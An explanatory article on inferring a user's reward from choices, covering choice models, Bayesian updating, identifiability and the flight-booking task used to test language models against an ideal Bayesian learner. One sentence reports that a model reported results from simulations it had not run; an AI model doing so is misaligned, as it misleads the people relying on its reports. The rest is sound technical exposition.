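# Inferring a user's reward from choices and feedback in simulated decision environments

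## What it means to recover a user's reward

Reward inference is the problem of estimating a person's preferences from what they choose or say. Economists have worked on it since the early 1970s, when they began to model how individual travellers choose between car, bus and train. Machine learning researchers work on it for a different reason. It is hard to write down a formula for what a good travel assistant or cleaning robot should achieve, and a program that optimises a poor formula can score highly while doing something nobody wanted. So they try to estimate the formula from human behaviour instead.

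An estimate of a real person's reward is difficult to check because nobody can look up the person's true preferences. Much of the research therefore uses a simulated user, a program that makes choices or gives feedback based on a reward function the researchers wrote. A learner, usually another program, infers a reward from those choices or that feedback, and the researchers compare it with the one they wrote.

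*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a flight-booking task adapted from Lin and colleagues (2022). Suppose a user in such a task has three flights to choose from. The first takes 10 hours 15 minutes with two stops and costs $100. The second takes 4 hours 24 minutes without a stop and costs $750. The third takes 7 hours 13 minutes with one stop and costs $370. The user books the second, so they evidently did not choose on price alone. But the second flight is both the fastest and the only one without a stop, so we can't tell from this booking which advantage the user was paying for, or whether they would still have paid at $900.

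### Weights and features

A reward function gives each option a number, higher for what the user prefers. The usual simplification is to make it linear:

r(o) = θ·φ(o) = θ₁φ₁(o) + θ₂φ₂(o) + …

Here φ(o) lists the measured features of option o, such as price and duration, often on a scale from 0 to 1. The vector θ lists the user's weight on each feature. A user who likes cheap flights has a negative weight on price, and a user who does not care about price has a weight of zero on it. Recovering the reward then means recovering θ.

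A linear reward fixes one exchange rate between any two features, so an hour saved is worth the same sum on a short flight as on a long one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) avoids this restriction by training neural networks to compute the reward from a simulated robot's or video game's observations, but the resulting reward can't be read as a short list of weights. With either kind of reward, a choice between options A and B depends only on the difference between their rewards, which in the linear case is θ·(φ(A) − φ(B)).

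### Three models of how users choose

To infer a user's weights from their choices, a learner must assume something about how weights lead to choices. This assumption is expressed as a likelihood, the probability that a user with weights θ picks option o from a set of options O.

The simplest assumption is that the user is deterministic and always picks the option with the highest reward. The likelihood is then 1 if o is the best option in O under θ and 0 if it is not. As Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, each choice then acts as a set of inequalities requiring the chosen option's reward to be at least that of every alternative. Any θ that violates one of them is permanently ruled out. Learning is fast if the user really is deterministic, but with any other user, a single careless click can eliminate the true weights.

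Slip noise allows for the careless click. The user picks the best option with probability 1 − ε and something else with probability ε, however large the difference in reward. In *B-Pref*, a set of tests for learning from preferences, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, include a simulated teacher who gives the wrong answer to one question in ten. Christiano and colleagues had real people in mind when they assumed a 10% chance of a purely random answer, on top of another kind of noise. Their reason was that human raters make some errors at a constant rate, even when one option is far better. (A random answer to a two-way question is right half the time, so their assumption puts a floor of 5% under the error rate.)

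Under logit choice, errors become rarer as more is at stake. An option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(o | θ, O) = exp(β r(o)) / Σ exp(β r(o′)), where the sum runs over every option o′ in O.

For two options whose rewards differ by Δ, the user picks the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)), where β is the rationality parameter. With β = 1, this probability is 52% when Δ is 0.1, 73% when it is 1 and over 99% when it is 5. At β = 0 the user chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the user becomes deterministic. Machine-learning papers often call this model Boltzmann-rational choice. It is the other source of noise in Christiano and colleagues' model. Lee and colleagues wrote a single simulated teacher with settings for both β and ε, which can reproduce all three kinds of user.

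Machine learning took the logit model from economics, which had built on work in psychology. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) traces probabilistic models of choice to the psychologists Thurstone (1927) and Luce (1959), who treated choice as inherently random. In 1974, McFadden derived the formula from people who maximise their utility without error. Each person's utility for an option is the sum of a part v, which depends on things the analyst can observe, such as fares and travel times, and a private part e, which the analyst can't observe. Everyone picks the option with the highest total. If the private parts are independent draws from a particular skewed bell curve, the Gumbel distribution, then the share of people who pick each option follows the logit formula exactly, with β inversely proportional to the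 spread of e.

McFadden tested the approach by predicting ridership on the Bay Area Rapid Transit rail system around San Francisco before it opened. The official forecast was that it would carry about 15% of work trips, while McFadden's team predicted 6.3%. The observed figure in 1975 was 6.2%. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden later attributed part of this success to luck, because the team had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus.

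How one reads β depends on the derivation. In McFadden's version, nobody errs, and the randomness reflects the analyst's ignorance of people's private reasons. In the machine-learning version, the user is usually a noisy optimiser. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves for step-by-step decisions that the economists' model and a standard machine-learning one, in which the agent gets a bonus for varying its actions, produce the same behaviour once the units match. Since one cannot tell the two models apart from any record of choices, calling the off-pattern choices "errors" is an interpretation built into the learner. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that noise of any strength is too simple an account of how people depart from optimal choice.

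### From choices to beliefs about the weights

Given a likelihood, Bayes' rule does the rest. The learner starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate θ, and after each choice computes the posterior:

P(θ | o, O) = P(o | θ, O) P(θ) / P(o | O)

The denominator is the prior-weighted average of the likelihood over all candidates, and it only makes the probabilities add up to one. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next choice.

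The three flights make a small example. Ignore the stops and put duration and price on scales from 0 to 1, so that the flights become roughly (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.4). Suppose the learner considers only three possible users, all equally likely at first, and then observes a booking of the second flight. The likelihoods of that booking are:

| Weights on duration and price | Best flight | Deterministic | Slip noise, ε = 0.1 | Logit, β = 5 |
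|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −0.5) | second | 1 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| (−1, −1) | third | 0 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| (−0.5, −1) | first | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

A learner that assumes a deterministic user assigns the first row a probability of 100%. One that assumes slip noise assigns it 90% and splits the rest evenly between the other two rows. Under logit choice (the last column), the posterior is about 60%, 29% and 10%, and a second identical booking would raise the 60% to 79%. Logit choice also distinguishes the two less likely candidates, which slip noise cannot do. The second flight is only slightly worse than the best one for a user with weights (−1, −1), so choosing it is a plausible mistake, but it is the worst of the three for a user with weights (−0.5, −1).

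With a short list of candidates, this arithmetic can be done exactly. With continuous weights or a neural network, it usually can't, so researchers approximate the posterior or use only the single reward that makes the data most probable. A program can then average θ over the posterior and recommend the best option under that average, as Qiu and colleagues' reference model does. For linear rewards, this gives the same recommendation as averaging each option's reward over the posterior, because an option's expected reward equals its reward under the expected weights.

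### Feedback that does not look like choosing

People also show a robot what to do, push its arm aside or switch it off, and Jeon and colleagues argue that a learner can treat all of these as choices too. Their formalism, reward-rational choice, requires the set of options the person chose from, which may be implicit, and a rule, called a grounding, that translates each option into a course of behaviour that has a reward. In a comparison, the set is the two courses of behaviour on display. In a demonstration, it is every path the person could have shown. In a correction, it is every push the person could have given the robot's arm, and the rule translates a push into the robot's planned path, smoothly bent to pass through the new position. The logit formula and Bayes' rule then apply unchanged. In their example, a robot crosses a room with a rug. A comparison between two paths that both reach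 the goal can show that the user wants the robot to avoid the rug, but it gives no information about the goal. A demonstration gives information about both, because the person could also have shown paths that don't reach the goal. The method's weakness is that the learner can't observe an implicit set of options, and if it assumes the wrong alternatives, it can infer the wrong reward even when the person's behaviour reflects what they want.

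### What unlimited data would settle

More data can remove some of the uncertainty about θ, but not all of it. A reward is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited supply would determine it, up to changes declared harmless. It is partially identifiable if unlimited data would only narrow it to a set of candidates. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this by treating a data source as a function that takes in a reward and returns the unlimited data that reward would generate. Two rewards with the same output are indistinguishable from that source. Whether that is a problem depends on how the reward will be used. For example, doubling every weight is harmless if the only goal is to pick the best flight, because the same flight still ranks first.

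A two-feature example shows how much reward recovery depends on the model of the user. Suppose flight A is 0.6 higher than flight B on the first feature and 0.5 lower on the second, a difference of (0.6, −0.5). Flights C and D differ by (0.5, 0.1). The learner can present each pair to the user any number of times.

A deterministic user picks A and C every time. That yields two inequalities:

0.6θ₁ − 0.5θ₂ > 0 and 0.5θ₁ + 0.1θ₂ > 0

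Together, the user's answers imply that θ₁ is positive and that θ₂/θ₁ lies between −5 and 1.2. The learner therefore cannot tell whether the user likes or dislikes the second feature, and asking the same questions again will not help.

Now let the user be a logit chooser who picks A 70% of the time and C 90% of the time. Under the logit formula the logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in reward, so the frequencies give two equations:

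0.6βθ₁ − 0.5βθ₂ = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85

0.5βθ₁ + 0.1βθ₂ = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20

Their solution is βθ = (3.82, 2.89), so the second weight is positive and 0.76 times the first. We can learn more from the noisy user than from the perfect one, because the error rate measures how close each decision was. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result for comparisons between stretches of behaviour. Answers with logit noise reveal how much better one stretch is than another (cardinal information), while noiseless answers reveal only which is better (ordinal information).

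A logit user's choices do not reveal β. A user with weights (3.82, 2.89) and β = 1 behaves exactly like one with weights (1.91, 1.44) and β = 2, so the learner cannot tell whether the user has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has milder preferences and chooses carefully. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, makes the same point for economists, who commonly set the parameter to 1 and estimate the products, and adds that the parameter still exists even though the data cannot identify it. The value of β matters when the learner applies the weights to a setting where people choose more or less carefully. One way to estimate it is the calibration phase used in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), in which the researchers give the user a known reward to pursue and find the β that best explains the resulting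 choices.

Slip noise provides no such extra information. With a fixed slip rate of 10%, a user who prefers A and C picks each of them 90% of the time, however large the reward differences are. The frequency reveals ε, but all it reveals about θ is the signs of the two reward differences, which the deterministic user's choices already revealed. Frequencies of 70% and 90% could not both come from one fixed slip rate. A learner that mistook these slips for logit choice would compute a weight ratio of one sixth, regardless of the slip rate or the user's real weights. This is a small example of misspecification, the mismatch between a learner's model of the user and the user's real behaviour. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their result for logit comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

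The deterministic user's choices reveal so little partly because the example has only two questions. If the user also chose between flights E and F, which differ by (−0.2, 0.4), a choice of E would show that θ₂/θ₁ exceeds 0.5, leaving a range of 0.5 to 1.2. With linear rewards and a free choice of questions, a learner could keep halving that range indefinitely. The example also assumes that the logit user's choice frequencies are known exactly, which is partly why those choices reveal so much. After 100 choices from each pair, the standard errors on the estimates of 3.82 and 2.89 would be about 0.5 and 0.7.

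### Certain users and certain outcomes

Researchers also call an environment "deterministic" when each action has only one possible outcome. This is separate from whether the user errs, and all four combinations occur. The environment in the flight task is deterministic because a user who picks a flight gets that flight, and it would still be deterministic if the user picked at random.

The distinction matters because a learner may be unable to choose well between uncertain outcomes even when the user never makes a mistake. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example with two actions. The safe action brings a reward of 0. The risky one has equal chances of a win, worth some positive amount w, and a loss of 10. For every positive w, a deterministic user who compares the three outcomes ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last. But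 the risky action has the higher expected reward only if w is more than 10. The learner therefore can't tell from these rankings whether to recommend the safe action, which is better if w = 1, or the risky one, which is better if w = 100.

There are two ways to infer w. If the user is a logit chooser, the log-odds of preferring the win to the safe result are βw, and those of preferring the safe result to the loss are 10β, so their ratio gives w/10 and hence w. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) restates the general result that, if β is known, the choice probabilities fix the total reward of each course of events up to an added constant, which is enough to determine the best way to act. The other way is to ask the deterministic user about gambles instead of outcomes. Someone who takes the even-odds gamble over the safe result has w above 10, and questions at other odds narrow the range further.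 The difficulty arises routinely in a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions in which each action may lead to several states.

### Scoring an inferred reward

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evaluation. If a known reward function generates the preferences, researchers can measure how much of that reward the trained program collects, but if the preferences come from a person's unstated wishes, researchers can only watch the program and judge its behavior. Simulated users allow the first kind of evaluation, and they answer instantly, which makes large experiments practical. However, they are less realistic than people. Qiu and colleagues describe their simulated users as highly simplified, and Lee and colleagues built error-prone teachers because earlier work had mostly tested against perfect ones.

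Researchers commonly use three scores. The most direct is the distance between the inferred weights and the true ones. If the scale of the weights is not identifiable, a fair comparison first rescales both vectors to the same length. For example, the estimate (3.82, 2.89) is far from the true weights (1, 0.76) but points in almost exactly the same direction.

Held-out accuracy is how often the inferred reward ranks the user's best option first in sets the learner has not seen. Qiu and colleagues compute it after every round on 100 new sets of three flights, where guessing would score about 33%. It does not depend on the scale of the reward or require access to the learner's internal weights, so researchers can also use it to grade a person or a language model.

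The remaining score, often called regret, is the true reward lost by acting on the inferred one. Ghosal and colleagues find the best behaviour under each reward, score both behaviours with the true reward, and take the difference. Lee and colleagues instead divide the true reward a program earns after learning from preferences by the true reward it earns when trained on that reward directly.

The scores can disagree, as the three flights show. Suppose the true weights are (−1, −0.5), so the flights are worth −0.95, −0.6 and −0.7. A learner that infers (−1, −1) recommends the third flight, and one that infers (−0.5, −1) recommends the first. Each recommendation counts as one miss in held-out accuracy, but the first learner's regret is 0.1 and the second's is 0.35. If neither price nor duration varied much among the flights on sale, both learners could have the weights quite wrong and still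 have almost no regret, though their regret could grow if the airline changed its fares.

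## Flight choices by 624 simulated users

The flight-booking task from the introduction is small enough for an ideal learner to work out exactly what to believe after every choice. Qiu and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2026) used such a learner as a standard for language models and then trained the models to come closer to it. Two members of the team, van Steenkiste and Linzen, note in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that the ideal calculation is difficult to specify in many real-life settings. In this task, the learner only has to rule out possible users whose preferences conflict with the choices observed. Because the user never errs and every booking has a certain outcome, the task also shows how much a learner can miss even without user error or uncertain outcomes.

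### The flights and the users

Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. The number of stops has three possible values, and each of the other features has 11, evenly spaced between 0 and 1. That makes 3 × 11³ = 3,993 possible flights and more than ten billion possible sets of three. In the example dialogues, departures run from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., durations from 30 minutes to 20 hours and prices from $100 to $1,000.

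Each user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four features. A weight of −1 on duration means a strong preference for short flights, and 0.5 means a weak preference for long ones. There are 5⁴ = 625 possible combinations of weights. Qiu and colleagues dropped the user whose weights are all 0, which leaves 624.

Five values per weight is a coarse grid. If the example dialogues cover the full scales, one unit of duration is 19.5 hours and one unit of price is $900, so a user who wants short, cheap flights can value an hour only at about $23, $46 or $92. All 624 users also appear equally often, which makes the population odd. About 250 of them prefer expensive flights to cheap ones, and only 134 have no liking for longer journeys, extra stops or higher prices.

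In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights and recommends one to the user. The user then picks the flight with the highest reward, breaking ties at random, and tells the assistant which one it chose. The assistant learns the user's choice whether or not its recommendation was right, so it has no reason to experiment with its recommendations. The 100 held-out sets after each round come without answers, so the assistant learns nothing from them. The researchers ran three of these five-round series for every user and averaged the results.

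### The Bayesian Assistant

Qiu and colleagues' ideal learner, the Bayesian Assistant, is a short program that stores a probability for each of the 624 possible users, starting with a uniform prior of 1/624. It models users as deterministic, so each user's likelihood of making a given choice is one or zero. Bayes' rule then reduces to removing the users who would not have made the observed choice and rescaling the rest. Because the prior is uniform, the Assistant's belief after any number of rounds is uniform over the users who would have made every choice so far.

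The order of the choices makes no difference to that list. When Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) reused the task in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* and shuffled the earlier rounds, the Assistant's final score stayed at 81.1%.

The Assistant recommends the best flight under the average weights of the surviving candidates. Its held-out accuracy is 58% after one round and 81% after five. Qiu and colleagues also built a hotel version with the same structure, using distance to downtown, price, rating and amenities as features. The Assistant had the same accuracy there after one round and after five.

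Exact inference is easy because the list of possible users is short. With k features there are 5ᵏ − 1 possible users, so eight features would give 390,624. In variants with up to eight features, the researchers sampled at most 1,000 users for each number of features, and they note that the task becomes harder even for the Bayesian Assistant.

The learner misses 19% of the held-out choices after five rounds, mostly because five rounds of choices don't fully determine a user's weights. Ties account for a little of the shortfall. If the three values for stops were equally common, a user who cares only about stops would face a tie for the best flight in 44% of sets. If the score counts only the flight that the user happened to pick, a learner that knew this user's weights exactly would still be right only 76% of the time. But only four of the 624 users care only about stops, and ties are rarer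 for the others.

### Crossing out candidates

Some uncertainty would remain after any number of rounds, because doubling all of a user's weights doesn't change their choices. In Qiu and colleagues' example, a user with four weights of −1 always prefers the same flights as one with four weights of −0.5. The list includes 3⁴ − 1 = 80 users whose weights are all −0.5, 0 or 0.5, and each of them makes the same choices as another user whose weights are twice as large. At most 624 − 80 = 544 users can therefore be told apart. The labels "strong" and "weak" describe the strength of a preference only relative to the same user's other preferences.

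A version with two features is small enough to work through by hand. It has 5² − 1 = 24 users, whose reward vectors point in 16 different directions because some vectors are double others. In the two pairs of flights from the introduction, A differs from B by (0.6, −0.5) and C differs from D by (0.5, 0.1).

Suppose the user picks A over B. A candidate survives if 0.6θ₁ − 0.5θ₂ is positive, which is true of 12 of the 24. The user then picks C over D, which requires 0.5θ₁ + 0.1θ₂ to be positive and removes three more. The nine survivors are:

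(0.5, −1), (0.5, −0.5), (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (1, −1), (1, −0.5), (1, 0), (1, 0.5), (1, 1)

All nine like the first feature, but four dislike the second, two don't care about it and three like it. Three of them have weights exactly twice those of another, so there are only six distinct ratios θ₂/θ₁, ranging from −2 to 1. With continuous weights, the same two choices allowed any ratio between −5 and 1.2. The range is narrower here only because of the assumption that weights come in steps of 0.5.

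Now suppose that A and B come up again and the user picks B. All nine users still on the list prefer A, so this choice removes them all, and Bayes' rule gives a posterior of zero divided by zero. The Assistant has no way to record that the user probably slipped. It can also go wrong even if the list isn't empty, when a slip removes the true user but leaves others. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that one random choice lowers the Assistant's final accuracy from 81% to 68%.

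Adding slip noise fixes the calculation. Suppose the likelihood of a choice is 0.9 if the candidate prefers the chosen flight and 0.1 if not. Every candidate prefers either A or B, so the two contradictory choices multiply every candidate's probability by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and only the choice of C changes their relative probabilities. Twelve of the 24 candidates favour C, and their combined probability is 90%.

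| Choices so far | Likelihood of one or zero | Likelihood with 10% slips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 users, equally likely | 24 users, equally likely |
| A | 12 users left | 12 users who favour A hold 90% |
| A, C | 9 users left | 9 users who favour both hold 92% |
| A, C, B | No users left, posterior undefined | 12 users who favour C hold 90% |

When the user is deterministic, tolerating slips makes the learner only slightly less accurate in this example. After the first two choices, the tolerant learner gives nine users a combined probability of 92%, when it should be 100%.

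The Assistant recommends the flight with the highest expected reward, but held-out accuracy counts matches with the user's choice. The two criteria can favour different flights, which complicates Qiu and colleagues' description of the Assistant's performance as the best that any system could be expected to achieve. Suppose flight G differs from flight H by (−0.1, −0.8). The nine surviving candidates' average weights are about (0.78, −0.11), which put G very slightly ahead. Yet five of the nine give H the higher reward. G has the higher expected reward because the other four favour it by a larger margin on average.

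This is a sensible reason to recommend G if the aim is to please the user. It is a weaker reason when the user is deterministic, because some of the margins depend on the overall scale of the user's weights, which the user's choices can't reveal. For example, the users (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) make all the same choices, but the first has twice as much influence on the average. An assistant that recommended the flight most likely to be the user's favourite could therefore score slightly above 81%.

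### Which flights to show

Five rounds can teach the Assistant a lot or very little, depending on which flights they contain. If the user chose between C and D again, all nine remaining candidates would predict C, and the Assistant would learn nothing. A choice between G and H would leave either four or five of them.

Qiu and colleagues measure this with what they call the ground-truth information gain. If θ* is the user's true weight vector, q is the Assistant's probability and the user picks flight o from the set O, then

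g = log q(θ* | O, o) − log q(θ*)

The gain g is the increase in the log probability of the true weights. Because the user is deterministic, the true weights always have a likelihood of one, ties aside. By Bayes' rule, g therefore equals −log P(o | O), where P(o | O) is the probability the Assistant gave to the choice before seeing it. The Assistant learns more from choices it considered less likely. In the two-feature example, choosing A cuts the list from 12 to six, a gain of ln 2 = 0.69, while choosing C cuts it to nine, a gain of 0.29.

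In the main experiments, the researchers drew the sets at random. To study informativeness, they sampled 5,000 candidate sets, calculated the gain for each and selected a set with the value they wanted. They then related the average gain over five rounds to the final accuracy. The Assistant's accuracy rose steadily with the gain and was almost perfect after highly informative sets. So five choices by a deterministic user can be enough to predict nearly all their other choices, and the 81% largely reflects how informative the randomly drawn sets were.

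An assistant couldn't expect the near-perfect figure with a new user, because calculating the gain requires the user's true weights. The plot extends to an average gain of about 1.2 per round. If the logarithms are natural, five such rounds raise the probability of the true weights about 400-fold, from 0.16% to 65%. An assistant that doesn't know the weights can only look for sets with a high expected gain, which is at most ln 3, or about 1.1, for a choice among three flights. Five such choices also allow only 3⁵ = 243 sequences of answers, too few to tell 544 users apart. The assistant can still make good recommendations without telling them all apart, since users with similar weights agree about most flights.

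From the first question to a new user, the Assistant can learn more on average if the two flights differ in two features rather than one, even though the answer doesn't establish what the user thinks of either feature alone. If the flights differ only in price, 250 of the 624 users pick the cheaper one, 250 pick the more expensive one, and 124 choose at random because they don't care about price. If the flights differ by 0.6 on price and −0.5 on duration, only the 24 users who care about neither feature choose at random, and the other 600 split evenly. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a choice between flights that differ in only one feature could be more informative because it gives direct evidence about that feature, which is true for a person trying to interpret the answer. A set of three flights wastes an option if one flight lies exactly halfway between the other two on every feature,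 because that flight can never be the only favourite of a user with a linear reward.

Information gain treats all knowledge about the weights as equally useful. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, argue that an assistant should ask a question only if the answer is likely to improve its final decision enough to justify the user's time and effort. They define a question's value as the expected reward of the best recommendation after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus that of the best recommendation now.

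For example, suppose nine candidates remain and the assistant can ask whether the user likes high values of the second feature, dislikes them or doesn't care. The answer doesn't help it choose between C and D, because C is better under all nine candidates. But it does determine the choice between G and H, since G is better if the user dislikes high values of the second feature and H is better otherwise. Knowing the answer raises the expected reward of that choice by 0.22. The question has the same expected information gain in both cases.

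Dong and colleagues tested the idea on a variant of the flight task with eight features. A language model saw a user's choices from five earlier rounds and could ask questions, with a penalty for each, before recommending a flight from a new set. Across this task and three others, their rule matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The calculations used the language models' own estimates of the beliefs, so the results do not show how well the rule would work with an exact posterior like the Bayesian Assistant's.

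### Preferences that the design leaves out

The Assistant performs this well partly because its assumptions exactly match the simulated users. In the simulated data, users' choices always reflect their rewards and every reward function is equally common, which Qiu and colleagues describe as simplifications. People may violate both assumptions, as some do when they take the user's place in this task.

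The linear reward also rules out some ordinary preferences. Among flights that differ only in departure time, every user who cares about the time picks either the earliest or the latest, so nobody can prefer to leave around noon. If a real traveller did prefer noon, the Assistant would try to explain their bookings with other features, and might eventually rule out every candidate reward even though the traveller had made no mistakes.

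The simulated users' preferences are also essentially uncorrelated under the uniform prior, so learning that a user dislikes high prices doesn't help predict whether they mind stops. Real preferences are often correlated. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example that people who want detailed explanations often value worked examples too. Their method learns such patterns from other users' complete preference profiles, then uses Bayesian inference to choose questions for a new user and predict preferences it never asked about. In tests on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense reasoning, its answers reached 80.8% alignment with users' true preferences, against 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning, and it needed less than half as many interactions. A learner in the flight task has no such patterns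 to use and must infer a user's preference about each feature from that user's choices alone, which probably makes the task harder than it would be with a realistic population and a matching prior.

The users' weights also stay fixed for all five rounds, although Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences may evolve. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well conversational assistants keep up with such changes, cites psychological research showing that people partly construct their preferences in context and that these shift with experience, roles and life events. The user who picked A and later picked B may therefore have chosen correctly the first time and since changed their mind. The learner that allows for slips cannot represent this possibility because it ignores the order of the choices. The old choice counts as much as the new one, and the two cancel out. To follow a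 changing user, the learner would need a model of how weights change between rounds, which would give recent choices more influence.

A learner can be slow to adapt to a change in a user's preferences, even with regular feedback. *PREFER* (2026), a study of personalised review summaries, includes a simulated user whose known weights shift gradually from one aspect of the reviews to another. Both learners followed the shift with a lag because they received feedback only after each interaction. The one that selected review evidence for its summaries partly at random moved its estimate towards the new aspect more successfully. The researchers suggest that the randomness kept it from getting stuck on the kinds of evidence it had favoured early on.

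## Language models as the assistant in the flight task

The Bayesian Assistant starts with a complete list of the 624 possible users and the rule each one uses to choose. A language model in the same role starts with neither. Qiu and colleagues told their models in plain English that the user has fixed preferences, that the model must work them out, and that it should use its best judgment when unsure. A line of text described each flight, giving, for example, a 2 p.m. departure, a duration of 2 hours 30 minutes, one stop, and a price of $370. The model could learn only from its earlier recommendations and the user's replies, which stayed in the conversation.

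### Scores without extra training

The researchers tested eight models. Six have published weights: two sizes each of Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The other two, GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are available only through their makers' services. All eight date from 2024 or 2025, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers also recruited 720 people to play the assistant for 48 of the simulated users. The table shows the percentage of the user's choices that each assistant predicted correctly. Guessing would score about 33%.

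| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

Five of the eight models gained three points or less from four further rounds of feedback. The main exception, Llama 3 70B, gained 13 points, more than the human assistants did, but it needed five rounds to reach the score the Bayesian Assistant had after one.

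Qiu and colleagues tried several remedies on Gemma 2 9B. Its final score was 39% when they asked it to reason step by step, and 36% when they gave it the features as numbers instead of times and prices. With more rounds, it was still at 37% after 30, which suggests that the problem wasn't slow learning.

To recommend flights well, the assistant must infer what the user wants and then apply that to new flights. To separate these steps, the researchers asked Gemma to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5, and fed its ratings into the Bayesian Assistant's decision rule. These recommendations were right 48% of the time, compared with 37% for Gemma's own, so Gemma had inferred something about the user's preferences that it was not using. The researchers also put the Bayesian Assistant's posterior into the conversation in words, so that Gemma did not have to infer the preferences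 itself, but its own recommendations were still right only 38% of the time.

The untuned models' initial assumptions also fit this population poorly. van Steenkiste and Linzen write that such models often fall back on simple heuristics, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. This assumption doesn't help on average here, because as many simulated users prefer expensive flights as cheap ones, though it is a sensible guess about real travellers. Gemma's accuracy was lowest for the users whose weights were furthest from its initial assumptions. The Bayesian Assistant starts with exactly the right prior, so part of its lead comes from that prior rather than from how well it learns from choices.

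### Newer models on similar tasks

Results from 2026 come mostly from neighbouring tasks and suggest that performance depends heavily on whether the model can reason before it answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify an invented protein from the results of up to six experiments. There were eight possible proteins, and the models received the prior and the full probability rules for the experiments. Five open models, three of them from 2026, had to answer without reasoning first, and all did poorly. On average, their final probability for the true protein was over 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian learner that chose its own experiments. The newer models often named the most likely protein correctly but gave it too much or too little probability.

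With reasoning on, the three newer models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the exact learner throughout. In a harder version, where no formula gives the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro set the problem up correctly but then reported results from simulations it had not run. Once it could run code, it wrote a real simulation and matched the exact learner there too.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) also found that extended reasoning helped GPT-5. Models gathered evidence about four options over 15 rounds, and GPT-5 scored 52% on its final choice without extended reasoning and 80% with it. In *BayesBench*, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on tasks that included inferring a user's persona. Larger models accumulated evidence better and occasionally matched the Bayesian posterior.

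These tasks, or at least the protein one, are easier than the flight task in one respect, because the model already has the likelihood. In the flight task, it has to form its own hypothesis about how users choose. A current model that can run code could certainly enumerate the 624 possible users and eliminate those that don't fit the choices, but only if it first guessed that rewards are linear, that each weight takes one of five values and that the user never makes mistakes. Longer and messier histories also remain difficult. In *HorizonBench*, the best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, correctly answered 52.8% of questions about users' changing preferences, where guessing would score 20%. The test keeps only questions that five other models got wrong without seeing the history. OpenAI's reasoning models chose answers based on outdated preferences about as often as its other models did.

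### Training on guesses and training on answers

Qiu and colleagues' own remedy was to fine-tune the models, which means training them further on texts made for the purpose. They generated ten five-round conversations for each of the 624 users, 6,240 in all, and trained the smaller model of each open family to predict the assistant's lines. Training took about an hour per model on four graphics processors.

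The researchers made two versions of the conversations. In the first, the assistant always recommends the flight that the user then chooses. They call this oracle teaching because only an assistant that already knew the user's preferences could do it. In the second, which they call Bayesian teaching, the assistant gives the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations. Many of these are wrong, particularly in the early rounds. Before the first choice, the Bayesian Assistant's average weights are all zero, so it has no basis for a recommendation.

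Both versions helped, and the wrong guesses helped more than the right answers. The table shows percentage accuracy after five rounds for flights and for two tasks the models did not train on.

| Task | Model | Untuned | Tuned on correct answers | Tuned on the Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |
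| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| Web shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 |
| Web shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

The tuned models also learned during the conversation. The Gemma model trained on the Assistant's guesses scored 57% after one round and 76% after five, close to the Assistant's own scores.

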